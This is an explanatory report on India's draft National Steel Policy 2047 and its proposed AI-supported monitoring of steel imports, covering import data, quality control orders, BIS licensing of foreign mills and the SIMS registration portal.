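# India's proposal to use AI to monitor steel imports

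## What does India's draft steel policy propose to do with AI?

The draft National Steel Policy Vision 2047 is a plan by India's Ministry of Steel to expand the country's steel industry over the next two decades. The ministry released it for public comment around the weekend of 10 and 11 October 2026. Most of the plan concerns furnaces, coal and iron ore, but in one passage the ministry proposes using artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor steel imports. The stated aims are to discourage imports of poor-quality steel and to detect abnormal import patterns early.

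These purposes require different information. Detecting an unusually fast rise in imports takes trade figures showing the tonnage, product, source country and price. Checking whether a particular shipment is bad steel usually takes a laboratory test or a trustworthy certificate. Either problem can occur without the other, since a sudden rise in imports may consist entirely of good steel. The published wording doesn't make clear which task the ministry wants AI to do, and newspaper headlines conflated the two.

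### The draft and its predecessor

The Ministry of Steel's *National Steel Policy 2017* (2017), which is still in force, appeared in the official gazette on 8 May 2017. It set a target of 300 million tonnes of crude steel capacity by 2030-31. Crude steel is the metal in its first solid form after melting. Mills roll or forge it into finished steel, such as sheet, bar or pipe. Open Magazine's *India’s next big industrial push is steel* (2026) gives the 2017 target for finished steel as 230 million tonnes. Years written like 2030-31 are Indian financial years (FY), which run from April to March, so FY26 is April 2025 to March 2026.

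Sandeep Poundrik, the ministry's senior civil servant, explained on 29 September why the government wanted a new policy. According to Webindia123's *India plans new National Steel Policy* (2026), he named artificial intelligence, machine learning and technology upgrades as issues that had received less attention in 2017, and spoke of a "course correction" on capacity and consumption. Imports were already a concern in 2017, when the ministry wrote in its policy that a surge in imports had brought weak prices, low profits, idle plant and some closures (text hosted by Invest India, 2017).

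The new draft's main target is 604 million tonnes of crude steel capacity by 2047. *Draft steel policy targets 604 MT capacity by 2047* (Mondal, 2026) puts that at nearly 2.75 times the present 220 million. As recently as May, a government backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau (PIB) gave the 2047 goal as 500 million tonnes. The ministry expects plants to run at 88 per cent of capacity and make 531 million tonnes of crude steel, while finished steel demand rises from 164 to 505 million tonnes and exports reach 45 million. It also wants to cut carbon dioxide emissions per tonne of crude steel from 2.54 to 1.54 tonnes. The projections assume economic growth of about 7 per cent a year, according to the Business Standard editorial *Steel ambitions* (2026). The ministry proposes to review them periodically, preferably every five years.

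Projected demand of 505 million tonnes and exports of 45 million add up to 550 million, at least 19 million more than Indian plants would produce. Unless the ministry worked out the projections separately and never reconciled them, India would have to import the difference. It imported only about 6.5 million tonnes of finished steel in FY26, so any monitoring system the ministry builds may have to handle far more shipments than arrive today.

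### The passage on imports

The wording of the import passage comes from a 13 October report by the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency. Business Standard published the report as *Proposed steel policy seeks AI-led detection of sub-standard steel imports* (2026), and The New Indian Express published it as *Proposed steel policy seeks AI-supported framework for early detection* (2026).

According to PTI, the ministry sees three problems for domestic producers. The first is sub-standard or "non-conforming" steel, which fails the Indian Standard that applies to it, for example in its chemistry, strength or dimensions. This definition doesn't depend on price. The second is import surges, meaning rises in imports that are sudden or large compared with the recent past. What counts as sudden or large depends on the threshold chosen, and PTI doesn't report one. The third is circumvention, in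 which a seller avoids a duty by sending goods through another country, altering them slightly or declaring them as something else. For instance, a pipe maker whose exports to India face an extra duty might ship through a neighbouring country and present the pipes as that country's product.

The ministry proposes a strategy based on quality assurance, fair trade and domestic capability. Domestic capability means that Indian mills should learn to make the specialised grades that the country now has to import. To oversee imports, the ministry wants what it calls an import governance framework, built on testing, certification, traceability and real-time monitoring, with "advanced analytics" to detect abnormal import trends early.

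In their ordinary sense, the framework's first three elements, testing, certification and traceability, concern the steel itself. Testing means measuring a sample against the standard. In certification, a body checks that a factory or product meets the standard and gives a formal assurance that it does. Traceability allows an official or a buyer to follow a piece of steel back to the mill and batch it came from. The fourth element, real-time monitoring, concerns the trade. Officials see import data as it comes in, when they might otherwise wait weeks for published statistics. PTI's account links the analytics to this monitoring. Officials could spot circumvention in the trade data, as an odd jump in shipments from a country that makes little steel, or in the traceability records, as a gap in one consignment's paper trail.

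PTI quotes one sentence from the draft that mentions AI. In it, the ministry promises to "continue" with measures to discourage "sub-standard low-quality steel", including "AI-supported import monitoring and other trade remedial measures".

The word "continue" is accurate because India already has both kinds of measure. According to TaxGuru, importers need either certification from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body, or a no-objection certificate obtained through the ministry's online import portal. India also levies extra duties on several steel products, which a minister listed for Parliament on 31 July in the Ministry of Steel's *Roadmap to Encourage Steel Industry* (2026).

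The word "other" is stranger, because it classes AI monitoring as a trade remedy in a sentence about quality. A trade remedy is an extra duty that a government imposes after an investigation to counter unfairly low prices, foreign subsidies or a harmful surge in imports. None of those grounds depends on whether the steel meets a standard. Loose drafting may explain the wording, but Poundrik had made the same connection two weeks earlier. In IANS's *India targets 600 MT steel capacity by 2047, new policy soon* (2026), the secretary speaks of discouraging "cheap and sub-standard" imports and names safeguard and anti-dumping duties as ways to do it. Officials seem to treat low price and low quality as one problem, and a monitoring system designed on that assumption would tend to flag cheap steel.

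The ministry also sets limits on the trade measures it proposes. PTI reports that anti-dumping, countervailing and safeguard measures should follow where the authorities have established unfair practices, in coordination with the Directorate General of Trade Remedies (DGTR), which investigates such cases. The measures should be targeted and proportionate, so that manufacturers that use steel can still buy it at affordable prices. Specialised grades that Indian mills do not make in sufficient quantity should remain available from abroad. The Business Standard editorial, which does not mention the AI monitoring, approves of this balance and warns that protection cannot replace gains in productivity.

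More than 60 per cent of India's steel imports come from countries with which it has free trade agreements, according to the draft. This helps explain why the ministry is looking beyond ordinary customs duty. Such agreements lower or remove duties on much of the trade between partners, so for steel that qualifies, the government has largely given up the simplest way of holding back imports. That makes quality rules and trade remedies more important to domestic producers.

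### Sub-standard steel in the headlines, import trends in the text

In both newspapers, the text of the article differs from the headline, which suggests a system that detects bad steel.

| Where the wording appears | What AI or analytics would do |
|---|---|
| Headline in Business Standard | Detect sub-standard steel imports |
| Headline in The New Indian Express | Detect sub-standard steel imports early |
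| PTI's opening sentence | Detect abnormal import trends early |
| The draft, as PTI paraphrases it | Detect abnormal import trends early |
| The draft, as PTI quotes it | Help to discourage imports of sub-standard steel |

PTI's report contains no promise that AI will judge the quality of a shipment. The headline writers apparently combined "early detection" from one sentence with "sub-standard" from another. The ministry does list AI monitoring among its measures to discourage sub-standard steel, but monitoring could do that without detecting any. Importers who know that officials are watching their declarations may become more careful about what they order.

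PTI's opening sentence also exaggerates the role of AI, though to a lesser degree. It describes an "AI-powered governance framework", but in PTI's later paraphrase of the draft, analytics supports one of the framework's four elements. Testing, certification and traceability can all work without AI, as they do in most countries.

### What the ministry has left open

PTI's report contains no description of how the monitoring would work. These matters remain open:

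- The system. "AI" could mean a machine-learning model trained on past shipments, or software that reads the certificates mills issue with their steel, or little more than a rule that raises a flag when monthly imports of a product pass a set level. These tools differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they make.
- The agency. The ministry runs the import portal, customs officers clear the goods, BIS certifies factories and DGTR investigates trade complaints. PTI mentions DGTR and the Department of Commerce, but in connection with trade remedies. It names no operator for the monitoring.
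- The data. Tonnage, price and origin would serve for spotting a surge. Test results and batch records would be more useful for judging quality. It also matters what "real-time" refers to, since an importer's advance registration, a ship's arrival and customs clearance can lie days or weeks apart.
- The budget. PTI gives no sum. For comparison, the government has put a figure of Rs 5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) on a proposed scheme for small steel producers, as Webindia123 reports.
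- The date. The ministry has attached years to its targets for capacity, demand and emissions, but PTI reports none for the import monitoring.
- The legal effect of an alert. An alert might hold a consignment at the port, send an inspector to take a sample, prompt a trade investigation or simply appear on an official's screen. For an importer this is probably the most important of the open points, because a false alarm that stops a shipment costs money and a false alarm on a screen costs almost nothing.

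The draft leaves out too much detail to make clear yet whether it proposes a new enforcement tool or better statistics. A policy covering two decades need not settle all of this, and ministries commonly leave such details to later orders.

### The ministry's other AI plans

The ministry had been promoting AI for months before the draft appeared, almost always for use inside the industry. In February 2026 it presented a roadmap on "Digital Opportunities in the Steel Sector" at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Lokmat Times, 18 February 2026). At an accompanying "AI in Steel" pavilion, steel and mining companies described practical problems and invited technology firms to solve them. The companies wanted less downtime, higher yield, safer work, better blending of raw materials, lower emissions and better forecasts of demand (Industrial Punch, 2026). They also discussed quality control,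 but as a challenge for producers in their own operations. Global trade comes up once, in a closing remark about the range of opportunities for AI, with no mention of checks on imports.

Later statements covered the same topics. In June the steel minister, H. D. Kumaraswamy, said that AI and related technologies could reduce unplanned downtime, human error and accidents, according to IANS's *AI, digital technologies to redefine India's steel industry*. In July a member of the upper house, Sikander Kumar, asked for the roadmap, budget and incentives planned for AI across the steel industry. The minister of state replied that the ministry had issued guidelines on digital technology for state-owned steel companies, but gave no budget. Kumar had also asked how the government was protecting the industry from dumped imports. The minister of state cited customs concessions and listed duties, but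 did not mention AI.

The Ministry of Steel's home page gives more concrete examples. State-owned companies use drones to explore for minerals, software to control the thickness of zinc coatings and models to predict the silicon content of the iron in a blast furnace. Most of the reported uses of AI in the new draft are still of this kind. Deccan Chronicle's *India Releases Draft National Steel Policy 2047* (2026) mentions AI for choosing coal blends, and Times of Oman's *India unveils steel policy, targets 604 million tonnes (MT) by 2047* (2026) describes AI and automation as tools for productivity, quality and resource efficiency.

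Import monitoring therefore differs from the way steel plants use AI, and experience from the plants may not carry over well. A furnace operator who relies on a model's prediction of silicon content can sample the iron and soon learn whether the prediction was right. The operator also owns the furnace, the instruments and the data. A government office monitoring imports would depend on what traders declare, and would learn whether a suspicion was justified only if somebody tested the steel.

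### Where the consultation stands

The policy was still a draft in late November 2026. On 26 November the Ministry of Steel's home page presented the 2017 policy as its steel policy, and the ten recent items listed there included neither the new draft nor a final version. The ministry's list of press releases, as of 23 November, included no adopted policy and no closing date for comments. It did include an announcement of an "Open House on Steel Import Issues" for 28 October, about two and a half weeks after the draft came out, but the title does not mention the consultation.

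Adopting the policy would not by itself create the monitoring system. The government published the 2017 policy "for general information", wording that places no duty on importers. If the new policy takes the same form, officials would still have to design and fund the system and find authority in another law or order to act on its alerts.

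## How much steel does India import, and how much of it is sub-standard?

Imports made up about 4 per cent of the finished steel India used in FY26, and no more than about 6 per cent in any of the previous four years. The government publishes these imports by month, country and product, but it does not appear to have published any figure for how much imported steel fails an Indian Standard.

### The annual record

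The annual tonnages below come from the Ministry of Steel's *An Overview of Steel Sector*, which has data to July 2026. The current-year tonnages come from the ministry's 5 December release, as reported in Times of Oman's *India's steel demand rises 7.6% in April-November, imports surge 33.3%* (2026). The last column is imports divided by consumption.

| Period | Imports (million tonnes) | Exports (million tonnes) | Consumption (million tonnes) | Imports as share of consumption |
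|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY22 | 4.67 | 13.49 | 105.75 | 4.4% |
| FY23 | 6.02 | 6.72 | 119.89 | 5.0% |
| FY24 | 8.32 | 7.49 | 136.29 | 6.1% |
| FY25 | 9.55 | 4.86 | 152.13 | 6.3% |
| FY26 | 6.52 | 6.60 | 164.36 | 4.0% |
| April–November 2026 | 5.64 | 4.28 | 113.4 | 5.0% |

India imported almost twice as much steel as it exported in FY25, but in FY26 it was a net exporter by only 77,000 tonnes. It still spent more on imports that year, Rs 61,407 crore (614 billion rupees), than the Rs 48,585 crore it earned from exports, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Import and Export of Steel* (2026), an answer given to Parliament on 7 August. Imported steel cost about Rs 94,000 a tonne on average, while exported steel earned about Rs 74,000.

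The small surplus in tonnage has since disappeared. Imports in April to November 2026 were a third higher than in the same months of 2025, and exceeded exports by 1.36 million tonnes. At that pace, full-year imports would reach about 8.5 million tonnes, still below FY25. Higher domestic prices are one likely reason for the rise. In November, hot-rolled coil, the most heavily imported product, cost 36 per cent more in India than a year earlier.

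Official sources disagree on how much imports fell in FY26. The Press Information Bureau's May backgrounder, *India's Steel Sector Advances Towards Self-Reliance* (2026), gives a fall of 46.47 per cent. The draft policy gives 32 per cent, and SteelOrbis' *India's crude steel output up 11% in FY 2025-26, exports up 36%* (2026) reports that the ministry announced 31.7 per cent in April. The lower figure is right, because imports fell by 3.03 million tonnes, which is 31.7 per cent of the FY25 total. Dividing by the FY26 total of 6.52 million tonnes instead gives 46.47 per cent, so the backgrounder's figure apparently uses the wrong base year.

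### Where the steel comes from

South Korea was the largest supplier in FY26, with 2.31 million tonnes, followed by China with 1.53 million and Japan with 1.32 million. Together they sent 79 per cent of the total. Vietnam was fourth with 0.28 million. China overtook South Korea in April to June this year, and for April to August Business Standard lists China, South Korea, Japan, Indonesia and Vietnam as the top five. The ministry's answer to Parliament does not list Indonesia separately, so its steel is presumably counted under "others".

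The draft's statement that over 60 per cent of imports come from free trade partners fits the FY26 figures. India has trade agreements with South Korea, Japan, Nepal, and the Southeast Asian bloc that includes Vietnam and Thailand. These five countries supplied 62 per cent of the tonnage, including 56 per cent from South Korea and Japan. Their share fell to 53 per cent in April to June 2026 as shipments grew from China, which has no such agreement with India. Including Indonesia, another partner, would raise that share somewhat.

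Most of the increase in India's steel imports in FY25 came from Japan, whose shipments grew from 1.27 to 2.02 million tonnes. Public debate concentrates on China, but the Ministry of Steel's *Rising Steel Imports* (2025), a reply to a parliamentary question, shows that shipments from China fell by 5.8 per cent that year, while Vietnam's fell by 5.4 per cent and South Korea's rose by 5.3 per cent.

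Indian steelmakers allege that Chinese companies invest in plants in countries that have trade agreements with India, such as Vietnam, and route their steel through those countries to use the agreements, India Seatrade News reports. Import totals by country cannot show whether this is true, because rerouted steel would be recorded under the partner country. Customs officers detected 34 cases of evasion in FY24 (Rs 67 crore in evaded duty), 44 in FY25 (Rs 479 crore) and 20 in the first eight months of FY26 (Rs 32 crore). But the ministry's count does not separate rerouting from other duty evasion or from under-invoicing, where an importer declares too low a price. These are all customs offences, and the steel involved may be of good quality.

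### What India buys

Nearly nine-tenths of India's steel imports by weight are flat steel, meaning sheet, strip and plate. Hot-rolled coil is the basic form, which other manufacturers turn into pipes or roll again. Cold-rolled sheet is thinner and smoother, and suits car bodies and appliances. Electrical sheet has magnetic properties that suit it to the cores of transformers and motors.

| Product | FY25 (thousand tonnes) | FY26 (thousand tonnes) | Average value in FY26 (rupees per tonne) |
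|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled coil and strip | 3,962 | 2,313 | 62,500 |
| Cold-rolled coil and sheet | 1,563 | 1,175 | 121,500 |
| Galvanised sheet and coil | 1,356 | 1,010 | 86,900 |
| Plates | 1,182 | 670 | 84,800 |
| Electrical sheet | 490 | 492 | 140,400 |
| Pipes | 458 | 378 | 130,200 |
| Bars and rods | 462 | 347 | 131,200 |
| All finished steel | 9,551 | 6,524 | 94,100 |

Hot-rolled coil accounts for more than half of the fall in steel imports in FY26. The year began with a new 12 per cent safeguard duty on some flat products. Imports of electrical sheet did not fall. Buyers of ordinary coil can switch to an Indian mill when foreign steel becomes more expensive, but few Indian mills make some of the electrical grades. Electrical sheet made up 7.5 per cent of the tonnage in FY26 and 11 per cent of the import bill.

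The Ministry of Steel (2025) acknowledged "continued reliance on imports for certain specialised grades" when it suspended enforcement of 55 steel standards in November 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* says the suspension is meant to maintain the supply of grades with "limited or no domestic production".

Scarcity explains only part of India's spending on steel imports. Importers must register steel shipments in advance on the Ministry of Steel's portal, the Steel Import Monitoring System (SIMS). The ministry's *Steel Import Monitoring System (SIMS)* (2024) summarises what they entered. Products that were also available in India made up 53 per cent of the value registered in February 2024, and 44 per cent on average over the three months to February. These figures are rough because they rest on importers' own descriptions, which the ministry had not verified, and because they include scrap,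 screws and other goods outside finished steel. Some importers said they bought products abroad that were available in India because of price, and others because of quality, so at least some buyers consider foreign steel better.

### Failing, unlicensed and merely cheap

Complaints about "sub-standard" imports often group together steel that fails a standard, sound steel from a factory without a BIS licence, and steel that costs less than Indian mills would like. A shipment can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and each needs different proof. Proving that steel fails a standard requires a test result or a certificate with values outside the standard's limits.

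A quality control order makes an Indian Standard compulsory for a product, and any factory covered by the order must hold a licence from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), wherever it is. In August 2024, BIS searched a factory in Pulwama, in Jammu and Kashmir, and found it casting steel ingots without a licence (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The inspectors recorded a violation of the steel quality control order, which is an offence whatever the quality of the ingots. Likewise, nobody can lawfully import steel covered by an order from a foreign mill that never applied to BIS, even if the steel is excellent.

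A dispute with Japan in late 2024 shows how easily paperwork problems can be mistaken for poor quality. At that time, importers needed a no-objection certificate from the ministry for steel grades outside the BIS standards. The ministry has since abolished this requirement for steel that no quality control order covers. According to a ministry statement reproduced by Kainaaz Associates, it had received 735 applications for Japanese steel by the end of October and had cleared 594 of them by 26 November. The remaining 141, or 19 per cent, are not a failure rate, because the ministry said only that these applications were "not as per norms", as India Seatrade News also reported, and did not claim that any steel had failed a test.

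The Japanese embassy described the matter as an administrative hold-up. In a letter quoted in SteelOrbis' *India's steel ministry detects imports of steel not conforming to mandatory quality*, it complained that the committee that normally cleared such applications twice a month had not met since September, and that companies were paying "huge detention charges" for shipments stuck at the ports. The ministry suspected that importers were inventing grades to bring in cheap steel outside the standards, because it had received applications for 1,136 further grades within a year, most of them only slightly different in chemistry or dimensions. Importers may well have done this, but it would be evasion of a rule, and the steel would still need testing to show whether it was sub-standard.

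The third complaint, that imported steel is cheap, is the one steelmakers press hardest. Business Standard's *Chinese steel imports remain a threat to Indian industry* (18 November 2026) focuses on cheap imports and the demand for stronger protection. Low prices may justify a trade remedy, but they are weak evidence about quality, since a mill with spare capacity may sell good steel at a loss. Whether steel is cheap can be judged only by comparing prices for the same product and grade. Chinese steel cost India an average of about Rs 90,000 a tonne in FY26, compared with about Rs 75,000 for South Korean steel, probably because China sends more stainless steel, which is expensive.

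Officials had spoken of cheap and sub-standard imports together before Poundrik did. In November 2024 Kumaraswamy, the steel minister, responded to industry complaints about cheap imports by saying that steel companies "are telling some substandard material is getting imported", as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Steel Ministry looking into issues related to substandard imports*. Those companies compete with the importers. In a July 2025 statement carried by Lokmat Times, the ministry attributed "the possibility of the import of substandard steel" to excess capacity and falling consumption in certain countries. Excess capacity is a good reason to expect low prices, but the ministry offered no evidence that it also leads to low quality.

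### What officials have counted

On 1 April 2025 a member of Parliament asked about the volume and quality of steel imports that evade BIS rules, and whether enforcement had reduced imports of sub-standard steel. The Ministry of Steel's reply, *Quality of Steel Import* (2025), describes the licensing rules and the 151 standards then in force but gives no tonnage, failure rate or trend. Three days later four members of the upper house asked similar questions. The ministry's reply, *Quality Control Measures for Imported Steel Products* (2025), again describes the rules and adds that the government had not assessed the effect of the quality orders on domestic steel production and consumption.

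The closest available count of sub-standard imports covers all goods, not just steel. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *Import and Sale of Substandard Goods* (2025) reports that customs and revenue-intelligence officers booked 206 cases of "substandard goods" worth Rs 206.62 crore between April 2024 and February 2025. These include breaches of BIS rules, food standards and intellectual property rights. Even if every case had involved steel, the total would have been about a quarter of 1 per cent of that year's steel import bill. This doesn't prove that sub-standard steel is rare, because the number of cases depends on how many shipments officers examine and how closely, and the government gives neither detail for steel.

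Laboratory capacity is probably not the main obstacle to a better figure. BIS laboratories tested 18,622 samples across all products in 2013-14 and 101,413 in a more recent year, according to the Department of Consumer Affairs (2024). BIS has also published a pass rate for toys. The Week's *Over 91 pc of toys tested by BIS found compliant* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of 17,860 samples had met the toy quality order since January 2021. A similar figure for steel, with imported and domestic samples listed separately, would largely answer the question of how much imported steel is sub-standard.

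### Domestic steel as a comparison

Evidence about Indian steel is also thin and concerns only reinforcing bars, the ribbed rods that builders set in concrete. In 2018 an organisation called the First Construction Council reported that 18 of 26 Indian brands had failed quality tests at a private laboratory. The council had bought the bars on the open market in Delhi. BIS wanted the laboratory to retest what remained of the samples, but the laboratory needed the council's permission, and the council refused. BIS therefore neither confirmed the result nor acted on it, as the minister explained in the Ministry of Steel's *Iron Rods Failing in Lab Sample Test* (2019). The ministry repeated this account in *Quality Test for Steel Bars* (2021).

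A failure rate of 69 per cent from an organisation that would not allow a retest deserves little weight. A later trade-press test, Equipment India's *36 TMT Bars Put to the Test*, reported better results. The domestic 10-millimetre bars were within the carbon and sulphur limits, and every sample passed the bending tests. However, the magazine has no elongation results for that group and prints a ratio of tensile to yield strength of about 0.05, which is impossible because the ratio cannot be below 1. Neither test gives a usable national failure rate. Both also cover a product India imports little of, since bars and rods of all kinds make up 5 per cent of steel imports.

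Imports make up 4 per cent of consumption, so imported steel would have to fail about 24 times as often as domestic steel to make up half of the sub-standard steel in India. If, for example, 10 per cent of imports and 1 per cent of domestic steel failed, domestic mills would still produce about 70 per cent of the sub-standard steel. A policy meant to protect people from weak steel would therefore have to check steel from Indian mills as well as imports.

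### Why the missing rate matters for detection

Nobody can predict how useful an alert would be without knowing what share of consignments are sub-standard. Suppose that a system screens 10,000 consignments, catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. If one consignment in a hundred is bad, it will flag 90 bad consignments and 495 good ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts will be correct and it will mostly hold up honest importers. If one in ten is bad, the same system will flag 900 bad consignments and 450 good ones, so 67 per cent of its alerts will be correct and it might repay its cost.

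The ministry would also need to know the share of imports that is sub-standard to judge whether the system works. If inspectors find more bad steel after it starts, the system may be working, imports may have got worse, or inspectors may be testing more. A baseline requires tests on randomly chosen consignments of each product. Refused applications and seizures cannot provide one, because officials chose those cases on suspicion or for faults in the paperwork. The sample need not be large. If 8 of 400 randomly chosen consignments of hot-rolled coil failed, the true rate for that product would probably lie between 1 and 4 per cent.

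## How is imported steel checked today?

India checks imported steel mainly through documents. The standards body BIS inspects and licenses foreign mills, importers register their shipments with the Ministry of Steel before arrival, and customs officers check the registration at the port and collect duty. None of the routine steps these bodies describe includes a laboratory test of the arriving steel.

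Suppose that an Indian appliance maker wants to buy a coil of cold-rolled sheet from a mill in Japan.

### Licensing the mill

The first check takes place at the mill, often long before anyone orders the coil. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) runs a certification scheme for factories outside India. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the manufacturer can apply, so the appliance maker cannot get a licence on the mill's behalf. Each licence covers one product standard at one site, so a company making both cold-rolled and galvanised sheet at each of two plants would need four licences. The manufacturer must also appoint a representative living in India who accepts responsibility for compliance, which gives BIS someone it can hold accountable under Indian law.

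The mill must have its own test equipment and staff competent to use it, according to *Who can apply* by the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS). BIS inspectors then visit the mill, inspect its production and testing facilities and take samples, according to Legal 500's *Foreign Manufactures Certification Scheme*. The mill sends the samples to India for testing at its own expense, because BIS accepts results only from its own laboratories or those it recognises. BIS does not accept a report from an accredited Japanese laboratory, or one that tests the steel against a foreign standard.

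BIS takes about six months on average to grant a licence after receiving a complete application. The licence runs for up to two years at first, and BIS can then renew it for up to five. The mill marks its products with the BIS standard mark, known as the ISI mark. BIS keeps the factory under surveillance, according to India Briefing's *BIS Certification in India (FMCS Scheme I)*.

Licensing is the only routine stage at which an Indian public body obtains test results on a foreign mill's steel, and those results cover only the samples tested. If the mill rolls a coil for an appliance maker 18 months after the inspection, the buyer is relying on the mill's own quality control at the time of rolling.

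### The order that makes the licence compulsory

A BIS licence is voluntary for most products but mandatory for steel under a quality control order. The current steel order dates from August 2024, and its main provisions also appear in the February 2024 version, which TaxGuru reproduces. That version lists IS 513 as the standard for cold-rolled sheet, IS 1079 for hot-rolled sheet and IS 277 for galvanised sheet.

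Steel under the order must meet its standard and carry the mark. Every consignment must also come with the licensed manufacturer's test certificate, which must bear the same mark. Steel that fails the standard must be scrapped. BIS enforces the order, and anyone who breaks it can be punished under the Bureau of Indian Standards Act of 2016.

The test certificate is the document that describes a steel coil most directly. It normally gives the chemical composition and strength that the mill measured on the batch. It is useful if the buyer trusts the mill to test its own goods, but the buyer also has to trust that the certificate is genuine and belongs to that coil.

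Deciding whether the order applies to a product can be difficult. The order lists tariff codes, the numbers under which customs classifies goods, but a draft of the later version, the Ministry of Steel's *Steel and Steel Products (Quality Control) Order, 2024* (2024), calls the codes "generic and indicative". Whether the order applies depends on whether an Indian Standard covers the steel. One code for hot-rolled coil, 72083840, appears in the February version under separate standards for general-purpose sheet, gas-cylinder steel, weather-resistant steel and fire-resistant steel. An officer or computer program with only the code cannot tell which of these standards the coil should meet.

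Much of the steel that enters India falls outside the orders. In February 2024, tariff codes with an active order accounted for 36 per cent of the value that importers registered, which includes scrap and screws, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Report on import registrations till February 2024* (2024). The share has probably changed since, partly because the ministry has suspended enforcement of dozens of standards.

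### Unlicensed mills and unlisted grades

If the order covers the coil but the Japanese mill has no licence, the coil can be imported only with an exemption. A committee of BIS officials, outside experts and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), which administers import rules, decides on each application. The Ministry of Steel confirmed this arrangement in *Process for grant of Quality Control Order exemption for import of steel* (November 2025). The lawyers Notani, Ghei and colleagues pointed out in *Ministry of Steel* (2025) that the 2020 order setting up the committee was not publicly available, which left applicants unsure of the procedure.

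Until that month, steel that no quality control order covered needed the no-objection certificate at issue in the 2024 dispute with Japan. The ministry had introduced this check in October 2023, and its technical committee examined the applications. The Ministry of Steel's *Terms and Conditions for Importers for NOC* set three requirements for the grade:

- No existing Indian Standard covered it.
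- No Indian manufacturer could supply it.
- No grade that Indian mills made, or that an Indian Standard covered, could replace it.

Two of these requirements concern the availability of Indian steel and have little to do with quality. The certificate therefore also protected domestic mills.

Importers applied for the quantity they needed over six months and then entered each consignment against that total, while the system tracked the balance. If a consignment's papers differed from those in the application, the ministry could refuse the importer further certificates for a year. The procedure was slow, but specialists looked at the technical details of an unusual grade before it was imported.

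Since November 2025, importers of steel not covered by the orders have been able to register shipments without approval by selecting the grade on the ministry's portal, according to press releases reproduced in A2Z Taxcorp's *Ministry of Steel Introduces ‘SARAL SIMS’ to Make Steel Import Registration Easier*. The ministry said it had entered all such grades on the portal. A week later, Notani and colleagues warned that importers of any grade missing from the portal could neither register it nor apply for an exemption, so an omission could block a shipment of good steel.

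Exemptions were still on the agenda of the ministry's October 2026 open house, for which each company had to state its issue in 50 words or fewer (Prokerala, *Govt to hold open house on steel import issues on Oct 28*, 2026).

### Registering the shipment

Once the mill's status is clear, the appliance maker registers the coil on SIMS, the ministry's import portal. The government introduced SIMS in September 2019 and made it compulsory that November. According to a government statement on TaxTMI, the government changed the import status of 284 steel tariff lines from "free" to "free subject to compulsory registration". The number of lines had grown to more than 542 by the time of the Ministry of Steel's later *List of FAQs that could be relevant for a SIMS portal 2.0*.

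An importer needs one registration for each customs entry. A registration can cover several products if they have the same manufacturer, exporter, country of origin and port of export. SIMS issues a registration number as soon as the importer submits the form and pays the fee, so no official has to read the form first. Automatic registration suits the original purpose of SIMS, which the Ministry of Steel described in 2019 as providing statistics on steel imports before they arrive.

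The ministry published a completed sample form that year. It had 27 entries for the importer to fill in, including:

- the names, addresses and countries of the exporter and the manufacturer
- the country of origin, the ports and the expected dates
- the tariff code, the Indian Standard and a technical description with details such as carbon content
- whether the steel was "prime" or "non-prime", a trade term for steel that nobody has tested to the relevant standard
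- the quantity, the value including insurance and freight, and the intended use
- whether similar steel was available in India and, if so, the reason for importing it.

These details are enough to calculate a price per tonne and trace a simple route. The sample shipment is 6,015 tonnes worth about $3.3 million, or $550 a tonne. A Japanese company made the steel, and a Vietnamese company is sending it from Saigon to Chennai. This is a legitimate way to trade, but an official looking for circumvention would want to know both countries.

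The sample also contains several contradictions. The tariff code is for sheet that is not in coils, but the technical description is "HR Coils". The steel is more than 10 millimetres thick, but the selected standard, IS 6240, covers gas-cylinder steel up to 6 millimetres. The steel is marked as non-prime, yet the reason given for importing it is its better quality. The ministry invented the shipment to illustrate the form, so the errors are not evidence about real importers. In a real registration they would justify a query, and a few fixed rules could find all of them.

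Even a correctly completed form can leave out part of the steel's history. For SIMS, the ministry defines the manufacturer as the company that added the most value to the product. If one company melts the steel and another rolls and coats it, the form may name only one of them. In June 2025, the ministry tried to address this by requiring the input steel to meet Indian Standards too, and the requirement led to a dispute with importers.

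### The licence check

In July 2024 the steel minister launched an upgraded version, SIMS 2.0. The DGFT, BIS and the state-owned company MSTC helped develop it. The upgrade's main new feature was a set of links to other government databases.

The Hans India's *Govt launches upgraded Steel Import Monitoring System 2.0 Portal* reports the ministry's example of what the links allow. If an importer declares a source that BIS has not licensed, the ministry can decline to recommend the import. For the appliance maker's coil, software would search the BIS records for a valid licence matching the declared manufacturer and standard. If it found none, the ministry would have grounds to object.

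This check is a database match and needs no AI. A machine-learning model would make it worse, since it would only estimate whether a mill is licensed, and BIS already knows. A direct match also gives the importer a reason they can understand and challenge. The portal appears to hold records for individual licences, because the Ministry of Steel's *Notices & Bulletins* include a list of 202 licence numbers that it exempted from the rule on input steel.

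The match depends on an honest declaration. If a trader buys coil from an unlicensed mill and names a licensed one, the software will find a valid licence and accept the declaration. To catch the trader, somebody would have to compare the declaration with other evidence, such as the mill's sales records or the markings on the coil.

### How much notice the ministry gets

Importers can register from the 60th day before the expected arrival. The ministry has repeatedly changed the deadline, which has varied from 15 days to two hours before arrival.

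| Rule | Latest time to register before arrival |
|---|---|
| Original rule, 2019 | 15th day |
| SIMS 2.0 guidance, before June 2025 | 2 hours |
| From 20 June 2025 | 7th day |
| From 5 August 2025 | 7th day, but 2nd to 5th day for seven nearby countries |
| From 20 February 2026 | 3rd day, or 2nd day for Nepal, Bhutan and Sri Lanka |

The Ministry of Steel's June notice, *Modification in the requirement of the advance registration period in SIMS* (2025), also kept each registration valid for 75 days. That period still applies, but the seven-day deadline does not. In August the ministry relaxed that deadline for several countries with short sea or land routes to India, after "various representations" (Ministry of Steel, *Government revised the advance registration period to apply for registration*, 2025). The current rule comes from the ministry's February 2026 notice (Ministry of Steel,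 2026). Scrap and goods moving into the domestic market from special economic zones have a two-day deadline.

A ship needs more than three days to sail from Japan to India, so the appliance maker can lawfully register the coil while it is at sea. If the ministry then objects, the coil will probably wait at the port while storage charges accumulate. An earlier deadline would give officials more time to examine the entries and give the buyer a chance to cancel, but it would make urgent orders harder.

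### Less paperwork, less data

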